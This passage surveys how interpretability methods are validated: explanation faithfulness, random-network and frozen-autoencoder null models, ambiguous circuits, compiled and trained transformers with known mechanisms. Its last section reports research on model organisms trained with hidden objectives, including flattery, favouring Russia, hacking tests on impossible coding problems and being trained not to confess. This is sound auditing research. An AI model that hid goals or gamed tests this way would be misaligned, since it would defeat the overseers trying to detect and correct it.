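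An explanation can predict a model's decisions well while giving the wrong reason for them if the features involved are correlated. Suppose a model decides on loans by postcode, but its explanation cites income. If applicants with high incomes mostly live in the postcodes the model approves, an observer who trusts the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. Drawing altered questions from real records keeps them realistic but also preserves such correlations. Exposing the false reason would require applicants with high incomes in postcodes the model rejects, or low incomes in postcodes it approves.

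Conversely, an explanation can be accurate for one decision and useless for predicting the next. In the first dilemma, GPT-5.2 may have relied on a rule against intervening, and in the second on something else. Its first explanation would then have been accurate but no help in predicting the second decision. A user who wants to predict a model's behaviour has good reason to prefer a high NSG, but someone investigating why a particular decision went wrong needs an explanation of what caused it.

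Some newer metrics use the model's internal activity to measure the causal side. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) replaces internal signals, much as circuit researchers do, to test whether the same signals matter for the explanation and for the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes several metrics, based on blocking attention or on gradients, and checks them on two models whose written reasoning suggests they should differ in faithfulness. All the metrics separated the two models, but one ranked them in the wrong order, and the paper then adopted the gradient-based metrics as its main measures. With only two models to rank, a metric unrelated to faithfulness would have passed this check half the time.

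## What score a meaningless explanation receives

Interpreting a score requires knowing what score a meaningless explanation would receive. Researchers can measure this with a null model, which is a control with nothing meaningful to find, such as a network with random weights. If the null model and the real case receive nearly the same score, a high score is not evidence of a finding.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a dictionary captures what a network has learned. Suppose also that 95% of dictionaries that capture this would score above 0.85, but so would 90% of meaningless ones. A score above 0.85 then raises the probability only from 50% to $0.95/(0.95+0.90) \approx 51\%$. If only 5% of meaningless dictionaries scored that high, the same score would raise the probability to 95%.

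A null model tests different things depending on which part is random. Randomising the network shows whether the score depends on what the network learned, and randomising part of the method shows whether the score depends on what the method learned. Randomising the finished explanation shows whether the score depends on the explanation at all.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo and colleagues popularized the random-network check in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and recomputed the attribution maps. Maps from plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines, stayed much the same. The guided backpropagation maps therefore could not have been showing what the network had learned.

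Binder and colleagues argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) that the randomisation check has its own weaknesses. A map of pure noise passes easily because it changes completely when the network changes, even though it contains no information. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and channels that were strongly active there tend to keep a strong influence on the output. A faithful map should therefore stay partly the same, which may make it appear to fail the check.

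Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on five versions of each of several open language models from the Pythia family.

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Untrained | All weights, as they were before training began |
| Re-randomised | All weights, with the mean and variance of the trained ones |
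| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, except for the vectors that represent words at the input and output |
| Control | The input: each word enters the trained model as a new random vector every time it occurs |

Heap and colleagues used a language model to label 100 latents per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing, a method related to detection scoring. In fuzzing, a language model sees texts with certain words marked and judges from the label whether those words activate the latent. In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, and only the control was near chance. In the smallest model (70 million parameters), the randomised versions had clearly lower label scores than the trained one. The SAEs' reconstruction scores were broadly similar for trained and randomised models.

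The labels on the random models may be correct. A network with random weights still turns each word into its own pattern of activity, and an SAE can learn a latent for that pattern. The label "the word 'however'" may then predict the latent perfectly. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAE may correctly describe the little that a random network does. A high label score therefore shows that the label fits the latent, but not that the network learned anything.

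To see what the scores missed, they measured how widely each latent's activity is spread over different words:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activity that falls on word $t$. A latent that responds to one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low. But entropy cannot replace the label score, because it was also high throughout the control, where there was nothing to find.

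Karvonen and colleagues replied in an appendix to SAEBench. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-1B, both before and after the model itself was trained. Label scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, which largely agrees with Heap and colleagues. Scores on most metrics based on human-labelled concepts differed clearly between the two models, especially on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR). On the untrained model, the SAEs did about as well as the model's raw activations or worse.

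Their probing figures come from classifiers that read the raw activity without an SAE. The classifiers reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. A random network evidently preserves enough information about the words in a text for a classifier to infer much about its topic or language. The 10-point difference also shows that some of the gap between the two sets of SAEs was already present in the networks.

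The random model scored higher on one supervised metric, targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Karvonen and colleagues warn against treating this as a fault in the metric, because classifiers on the random model start from a lower accuracy, which makes the scores incomparable. They say the same problem affects SCR, which gave the expected result. Sparse probing is therefore the strongest evidence in their reply.

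### Freezing part of the autoencoder

In both of these experiments the SAE trained normally, so neither shows how much a score depends on what the SAE learned. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by keeping the language model intact and making part of the SAE random. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** Each latent gets a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder.
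- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each direction starts at random and may move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. After every training step, the procedure pulls back any direction that has gone too far.
- **Frozen encoder.** Each latent responds to a random pattern of activity that never changes. Training adjusts only the threshold for firing and the decoder.

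The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at once, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. The figures are averages over three seeds, except for the label scores, which come from one run. Causal editing is the RAVEL disentanglement score from SAEBench.

| SAE | Explained variance | Label score | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
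| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder, the best baseline in each case. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every metric. Across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three seeds per SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the scores are equal.

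The frozen encoder is the better null model for label scores and sparse probing, because these metrics ignore the decoder, and it does worse on them. Only about 30% of its latents had a label score above 0.7. Its probing accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing, so it still kept almost two-thirds of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to random patterns matching by chance in so large a dictionary.

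In causal editing, an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, the average of about 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving other facts alone. The frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above 0.5, about a quarter of the trained SAE's margin of 0.22. On the other two layers, even the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came close to those scores, but neither they nor the trained SAEs did much better than no edit.

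### How random a soft-frozen decoder is

The soft-frozen decoder nearly equals the trained SAE on label scores and editing, which makes it the most striking baseline. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that an SAE can score well with almost random directions. The soft-frozen decoder may instead learn a good deal.

A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If $r$ is the random start and $u$ is a useful direction at right angles to it, the constraint permits

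$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

whose cosine similarity with $u$ is 0.6. Two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of this layer typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$. A soft-frozen latent can therefore point towards a useful direction far more closely than a random one would.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature lies within the permitted range of any latent is below 1 in $10^{315}$. This rules out a close match, with a cosine of 0.8 or more, but not the partial match described above. The encoder can also learn without restriction.

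Their own test of stricter limits supports the rival reading. The next table combines it with their results for a decoder frozen at the same kind of random start. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table had a head start, because its random directions followed the overall spread of the model's real activity.)

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest cosine with a new direction $u$ | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Causal editing |
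|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Letting the directions turn by up to 18 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.95) raises explained variance from 0.43 to 0.69 and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. Ordinary training may not move the directions much further at first. In one normal SAE, most directions were still close to their starting points after 5% of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80 of an eventual 0.86. If so, the constraint resembles early ordinary training, and it handicaps an SAE without making it a null model.

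The probing results fit the rival reading less well, because accuracy was no higher with a soft-frozen decoder than with a frozen one. Whatever the soft-frozen decoder learns, it cannot contain a close match to most features, yet its label and editing scores are close to the trained SAE's. A score near the trained SAE's is therefore poor evidence that individual latents match the model's features, though the experiment does not show that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not of SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each metric separately.

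### Random concepts

Randomising the explanation takes less compute, since nothing needs retraining. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) does this for concept-based explanations of image classifiers. These explanations list concepts, each a direction in the network's activity, and give each concept an importance. To measure faithfulness, researchers use a rule called a surrogate to rebuild the classifier's output from the concepts, then compare the result with the real output.

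They constructed three explanations whose ranking from best to worst is known in advance. The first is perfect because it copies the weights of the classifier's final layer, so it reproduces the model exactly. The second keeps the same concepts but assigns them random importances, and the third uses random concepts as well. The table shows how often the output rebuilt from each explanation picks the same class as the classifier. The error over all class probabilities is in brackets, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

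| Measure | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval | 9.0% (0.87) | 9.0% (0.87) | 97.6% (0.13) |
| ICE-Eval | 100% (0.00) | 100% (0.00) | 3.3% (0.88) |
| SURF | 100% (0.00) | 97.5% (0.86) | 1.3% (0.88) |

C-SHAP-Eval ranks the explanations in reverse order. Its surrogate is a small network with a million trained parameters, which can presumably learn to predict the class even from random concepts. ICE-Eval detects random concepts but not random importances, because its surrogate does not use the importances. The only measure that passes is Kumar and Ahuja's own, SURF, which multiplies each concept's strength by its importance and adds up the results, with nothing to train. SURF's result also shows why the choice of class is a poor test, since random importances hardly change the chosen class even though the probabilities are badly wrong.

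The check suits SURF particularly well because the final layer of a classifier is a weighted sum, so SURF reproduces the perfect explanation by construction. The check does not apply to earlier layers, where the path to the output is not a simple sum. On the same classifier, explanations from CRAFT, a published method, picked the right class 90.6% of the time, but their error over all classes was 0.878, almost the same as the null score of 0.883 for a completely random explanation.

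Klotz and colleagues ran a similar check on SAEs for image models, comparing trained SAEs with an untrained SAE and with random activations. They tested their own two scores and three existing metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matching score | Agreement between latents and labelled attributes | Passes |
| Edited-image score (TAPAScore) | Correct response when one attribute changes | Passes, with a null score near zero |
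| Monosemanticity score (MS) | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Barely reacts |
| Feature monosemanticity score (FMS) | How well a predictor can relate latents to attributes | Fails on bird photographs, but not on everyday scenes |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay close together in the SAE's code | Prefers the untrained SAE |

CKNNA's higher score for an untrained encoder is not very surprising, because such an encoder is essentially a random projection, and random projections preserve distances well. CKNNA measures what it is supposed to, but that has little to do with interpretability. MS and FMS describe single latents, and Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that neither was designed to be averaged into a score for a whole SAE.

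In both studies, the only metrics that pass are the ones the researchers proposed. The other metrics' failures are still real, but the passes are less impressive because the researchers also chose the sanity checks. The null models are also extreme, so a metric that separates trained SAEs from random activations may still be unable to rank two trained SAEs.

### When many explanations pass

A test can also be uninformative without any randomness, if explanations that contradict one another can all pass it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine a single set of parameters. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests. The paper calls two explanations incompatible if both are meant to explain the same behaviour at the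 same level of simplification, but they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

They studied networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several programs can compute XOR. One computes $P$ = "at least one input is 1" and $Q$ = "both inputs are 1", then outputs 1 if $P$ is true and $Q$ is false. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true.

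Researchers use interchange interventions to find out whether a network runs a particular program. For the program with $P$ and $Q$, a test might go as follows.

1. Run the program on a base input, (1, 0). Here $P$ is true and $Q$ is false, so the output is 1.
2. Run it on a source input, (1, 1), where $Q$ is true.
3. Run it on the base input again, but with $Q$ taken from the source. The output is now 0.
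4. Do the same in the network: run it on the base input, but replace the activity that is supposed to hold $Q$ with its value from the source run. If the network also outputs 0, it passes this test.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the program give the same output:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{network output after swap } n = \text{program output after swap } n\big].$$

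As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy if the base and source are always the same input.

Méloux and colleagues found that several programs had a perfect IIA of 1 on the same network, and that one program could have a perfect IIA in several places. Searching for circuits first did not remove this ambiguity, because several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error and a single circuit allowed several consistent readings of its neurons. Such ambiguity is easy to produce. For example, a neuron that adds the two inputs has activity 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It computes $P$ if activity above 0.5 counts as "on", and $Q$ if the cutoff is 1.5.

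XOR is an unusually weak test, however. Its four possible inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source, and four of those pairs use the same input twice. Larger problems allow many more swaps, which could rule out more candidate explanations, but larger networks also have many more candidates. In some cases, more than one explanation may be correct. If a network computes something twice, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads, two different circuits can each correctly describe part of it. This reasoning does not apply to two conflicting readings of the same neurons.

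Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. If the goal is only to predict or control a network, any explanation that achieves this could be acceptable, but finding out which algorithm the network runs requires stricter tests or a combination of different tests.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

In a large network, the activity that holds a variable such as $Q$ is rarely a separate group of neurons. Researchers therefore first apply an invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, which rewrites the activity $h$ in new coordinates. Some coordinates, $q$, stand for the variable, and the rest, $r$, stand for everything else. The swap then becomes

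$$\phi(h_{\text{base}}) = (q_{\text{base}}, r_{\text{base}}), \qquad \phi(h_{\text{source}}) = (q_{\text{source}}, r_{\text{source}}), \qquad h' = \phi^{-1}(q_{\text{source}}, r_{\text{base}}),$$

and the network continues from $h'$. Training chooses the $\phi$ that makes the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's. Usually $\phi$ must be linear, in effect a rotation, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that.

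Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is empty. If $\phi$ can be any invertible function, then for any network and any algorithm there is a $\phi$ that gives a perfect match, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always produce different activity, in every layer.
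- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding. Roughly, the result holds because each input produces different activity, so an unrestricted map can implement the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. The map can identify the input from the activity, compute the algorithm's variable and store it in $q$. After a swap, the inverse map can compute the algorithm's output and return activity that makes the network produce it.

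The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained non-linear maps and tested them on held-out swaps. They used the indirect object task, with an algorithm whose one internal variable is the order of the two names. IIA was perfect on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000.

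In practice, even powerful learned maps cannot yet match every algorithm to every network, but they can match far more than they should. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, they reached over 80% IIA on a random network. But for one algorithm, which copies the first input and computes the answer from it, IIA stayed around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small in that case.

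The natural reply is to restrict the map to linear functions, and Sutter and colleagues agree that their result does not apply to those. In their language model experiment, linear maps reached near-perfect IIA only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose with the model's task performance. With linear maps, a random network scores low, so it is again a useful null model.

The restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, but there is evidence that they store some of it in other ways. A low IIA could therefore mean that the network does not run the algorithm, or that it stores the variables in a form the map cannot recover. A looser restriction would let the map recover such variables, but there is no principled limit on how loose it should be. Researchers who train classifiers on internal activity have long had the same problem and never settled how complex the classifier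 may be. One option is to report how complex a map has to be to reach a high IIA. As the Pythia model trained, simpler and simpler maps reached a perfect IIA, which a single score from the most complex map would have hidden.

Restricting the map also does not make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues found their competing programs by matching variables to subsets of neurons, without a powerful map. Linear maps also need their own null model, because earlier studies sometimes found that random networks scored above chance even with linear maps.

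## Networks built to contain a known mechanism

Random networks show what score a method gets when there is nothing to find. To test whether a method can find a real mechanism, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know, and they usually build one. They can write the weights directly from a program, train a network until it follows a program, or train one on data chosen to make it rely on a particular cue or adopt a particular behaviour.

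### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on each separate position into MLP layers and operations that move information between positions into attention heads.

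Their main example computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the text "xacx" the correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The program marks every "x", selects the current and all earlier positions, and averages the marks over the selected positions. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node per operation.
2. Work out which values each node can take.
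3. Translate each node separately into an MLP layer or an attention head.
4. Assign these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the shared memory that all layers read from and write to.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled network has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input (characters, positions and a constant), one holds the marks and one holds the answer. The network runs the program unless the compiler has a bug, so nobody has to test whether it does.

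Compiled models don't resemble any trained network, because most of their weights are zero and each variable sits in dimensions that nothing else uses. A method could therefore get a perfect score on compiled models and still fail on trained networks. Lindner and colleagues accept this and advise treating a test on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

They also tried to make the networks less tidy by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. The fraction program still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting program was almost perfectly accurate too, but its layers' outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's. Compression had made the network more realistic, but the program no longer described it exactly. The compiled network had used a separate dimension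 for each position an item could move to, while the compressed one seems to have stored the position as a single number.

### One program, two correct circuits

Even for an uncompressed network, the program does not determine which connections belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues showed this with the fraction program, which they call X-Proportion. Its working parts are the input, an MLP layer that marks each "x", an attention head that averages the marks, and the output. The head gets the marks from the MLP layer. It also has a direct edge from the input, but it uses that edge only for the position of each character, to distinguish earlier positions from later ones.

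Suppose a researcher ablates this edge on the text "xacx" by replacing its signal with zeros. The head can no longer distinguish positions, so it averages over all five (the four characters and a start marker that the network adds). The output becomes 2/5 everywhere, and the edge looks essential. If the researcher instead resamples the signal from another text of the same length, such as "caxa", the output does not change because the positions are the same, and the edge looks irrelevant.

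| Edge | Needed under zero ablation | Needed under resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Input to MLP layer | Yes | Yes |
| MLP layer to head | Yes | Yes |
| Head to output | Yes | Yes |
| Input to head | Yes | No |
| Input to output | No | No |
| MLP layer to output | No | No |

In their original tests of ACDC, Conmy and colleagues used the four edges in the zero-ablation column as the correct answer. They compared ACDC with subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which parts to keep, and head importance scoring, which estimates each part's effect from gradients. All three methods use or approximate resampling, and none fully recovered the four edges.

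Researchers usually score such a search by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that the method ranks a random correct edge above a random incorrect one. A flawless resampling search would put three of the six edges at the top and give the others an effect of zero. Its AUC would be 1 against the three-edge answer. Against the four-edge answer, it would rank six of the eight pairs of correct and incorrect edges in the right order and tie on the other two, so its AUC would be 0.75 if ties count as errors.

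Miller and colleagues reran the comparison with the resampling circuit as the correct answer, and all three methods recovered it perfectly. The same happened with a second compiled program, which reverses a text. They had also adapted the two rival methods to score edges instead of whole components. The methods had seemed to fail because the original correct answer assumed a different ablation. Even when the whole program is known, researchers still have to decide whether looking up positions is part of the task.

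### Training a network to follow a program

To get networks with more natural weights, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained small transformers to follow a specified circuit. The collection has 86 models. Of these, 85 follow programs compiled with Tracr, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect object circuit. Before training, Gupta and colleagues assign each step of the program to a component of the new network, such as a particular attention head. They then train for three things at once, two of which use interchange interventions (swapping in a value from a run on a second input):

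- **Behaviour.** On an ordinary input, the network gives the right output.
- **Swaps inside the circuit.** Swapping an assigned component gives the same output as the same swap in the program.
- **Swaps outside the circuit.** Swapping an unassigned component does not change the output.

An older procedure, interchange intervention training, leaves out the swaps outside the circuit, so components there can still affect the output. Suppose the program is $3x+2$ and the assigned component computes $3x$. Two spare components could compute $x$ and $-x$. These cancel in ordinary runs and when a researcher swaps only the assigned component, so the older procedure does not penalise them. But if the component that computes $x$ takes its value from a run with $x=4$ during a run with $x=1$, the output rises from 5 to 8, which the stricter procedure penalises.

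Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they passed every swap of both kinds on held-out inputs. They then measured how often swapping each component changed the output of their 16 main models. Some components outside the circuit had a large effect in networks trained by the older procedure, but such components had little effect in the strictly trained networks. This is good evidence that the strictly trained networks use the planted circuit.

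Replacing components with their averages gave the same result, but when they were replaced with zeros, components outside the circuit affected the output. The training allows a component to contribute a constant, which swaps and averages preserve but zeros remove. The planted circuits are therefore correct under resampling and mean ablation but not fully correct under zero ablation, much like the three-edge circuit for X-Proportion. This may partly explain why faithfulness misranked circuits so often under zero ablation in semi-synthetic models.

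These networks also avoid much of the objection about tidy weights. In the layer Gupta and colleagues plotted, the weights were distributed much as in a normally trained network. They also ran ACDC on both kinds of network and ablated the parts it rejected at different thresholds. The resulting changes in these networks' accuracy resembled those in normal networks more closely than the changes in Tracr's networks did. However, the models are still tiny, and each performs a single task.

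The training may also have distorted the results. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on the 16 models (p ≈ 0.0004), although the two had looked about equally good in earlier tests. Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until no errors remained. Small gradients would put methods that depend on them, such as subnetwork probing, at a disadvantage that might not exist in other networks. This cannot fully explain the result, because EAP-IG also uses gradients and did not differ significantly from ACDC.

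### Scoring explanations as well as locations

A planted circuit also comes with a description of what each part does. Khan, Kohli and colleagues used these descriptions to build AgenticInterpBench (*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, 2026), which labels 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits. They left out the indirect object task because a language model might remember the published answer. Each label has one of five roles and a short description. In the fraction program, for example, the MLP layer is an "indicator" because it marks each "x", and the attention head is an "aggregator" because it averages the marks.

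A language model agent receives the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs. It inspects each component, forms a hypothesis and tests it by intervening on the network. It must then name each component's role, describe what the component does, and work out the overall task. Two language models grade the descriptions of components and tasks, and the lower grade counts.

| Agent | Correct roles | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Correct tasks |
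|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% |

The role scores are less impressive than they look, because simple guessing also scores well. Of the 163 components, 72 are "mappers", so an agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. There are 43 attention heads, and exactly 43 components are labelled "aggregator" or "router", which suggests that attention heads only ever have these two roles. If so, an agent that answered "aggregator" for every head and "mapper" for every MLP layer would score 64% without running any experiments, only slightly below Qwen's 67%.

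Descriptions are harder to guess. The graders also agreed well with human raters on a sample of ten tasks, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76 for descriptions. But a description counts as correct only if it matches the program that Gupta and colleagues trained the network to follow. Méloux and colleagues found small networks in which several programs passed every swap test, so an agent could lose marks for an equally valid description.

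GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they made mistakes more often when testing those hypotheses. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% of Claude's. Khan and colleagues also applied the same procedure to an arithmetic circuit from Llama-3-8B, to see whether agents could explain a circuit that nobody had planted. Claude correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components.

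### Planted cues in images

Researchers who study image classifiers usually control the data rather than the mechanism. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built the BAM dataset by pasting objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Each of ten kinds of object appears equally often in each of ten kinds of scene. They used the same 100,000 images to train one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene.

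Removing the objects from the images tested whether the two classifiers relied on different things. The object classifier's accuracy fell from 91% to 10%, which is chance, while the scene classifier's rose from 94% to 95.5%. A good attribution method should therefore give a dog's pixels higher scores for the object classifier than for the scene classifier. This comparison does not establish how much the dog matters to either model.

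Yang and Kim could also vary how much a cue mattered. When the dog appeared only in pictures of bamboo forests, removing it cut the scene classifier's accuracy on that class from 97% to 78%. When the dog appeared in all ten kinds of scene, removing it cut accuracy only from 95% to 93%.

"Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance" proposes three metrics for testing attribution methods on images with objects pasted into scenes. The first compares the object's attribution score in a classifier trained to label objects with its score in one trained to label scenes. The second counts how often, in the scene classifier, the pasted object gets a lower score than the scenery it covers. The third checks that attributions barely change when someone adds a patch that has almost no effect on the output. The metrics ranked attribution methods differently, so researchers still had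 to choose a metric even with a planted cue.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used questions about computer-generated scenes, such as "What colour is the small sphere?", to identify the object that matters. They compared ten attribution methods, and some results contradicted earlier comparisons. Ground truth based on the question is less reliable than ground truth checked by removal, because a network might find the right object partly by ruling out the others.

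### Language models with a planted secret

A model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to show a particular behaviour. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained one with the hidden objective of getting high scores from the reward models that grade answers during training. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded. People who know the answer cannot repeat the exercise, so later benchmarks use AI investigators.

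In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either chats that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by using a method that also penalises confessions. To check that the behaviours had been planted, they tested each model on 50 scenarios. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

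An AI investigator chats with each model and succeeds if any of its ten guesses is correct. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which uses another language model to write many openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Interpretability tools helped mainly on models trained on documents and then trained to imitate evasive answers, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. They slightly reduced success on models trained with penalties for confessing.

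This score depends on the investigator as well as the tool. One model, for example, cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found active features related to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a tool's output lacks the relevant information.

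In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted a more exact mechanism. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information. Each model follows a random decision tree that uses one to four of those pieces, and was included only if its accuracy exceeded 95%. An AI agent sees ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicts the rest.

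| Information given to the agent | Accuracy, models trained without explanations | Accuracy, models trained to explain truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| With relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| With plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| With sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| With circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| With the model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% |

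Relevance patching, a refinement of gradient attribution, was the best interpretability tool, but a model's own explanations helped more when they were truthful. If a benchmark omits this comparison, a tool could get credit for a discovery that the investigator could have made by asking the model.

### The same behaviour by another route

Testing a planted behaviour confirms what the model does, but not how. To examine how much this matters, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in conversations about the military, using seven training methods and two base models. For each quirk, they matched the models on how often the quirk appeared, in most cases to within 6 percentage points.

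Interpretability scores still varied widely, and which training method hid a quirk best often depended on the quirk, the base model or the tool. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, though this was tested on only one quirk. The largest drop in scores came from distillation, in which a model learns the quirk by imitating the answers of another model that has it. Activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activity in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones.

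Researchers often worry that narrow training leaves obvious traces that make a planted behaviour unrealistically easy to find. Narrow training can also damage the model, which makes the behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 of Pando's models and found that their chat quality had fallen to 85.7% of the base model's. They retrained the models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

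They found a similar pattern in 19 of the submarine, food and baking models from the *Lottery* study, where the logit lens score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. These are correlations, and the choice of training method could affect both. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues mix the weights of the trained model with those of the base model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{base}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

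A smaller $q$ makes the model more natural but the behaviour weaker, so the builder has to find a value that keeps the model natural enough and the behaviour strong enough.

Training on activation swaps, as in InterpBench, more directly addresses the worry that a network might produce the behaviour by another route, because it constrains the mechanism as well as the behaviour. But someone must first write the mechanism down, and nobody can yet do that for flattery or a hidden loyalty.

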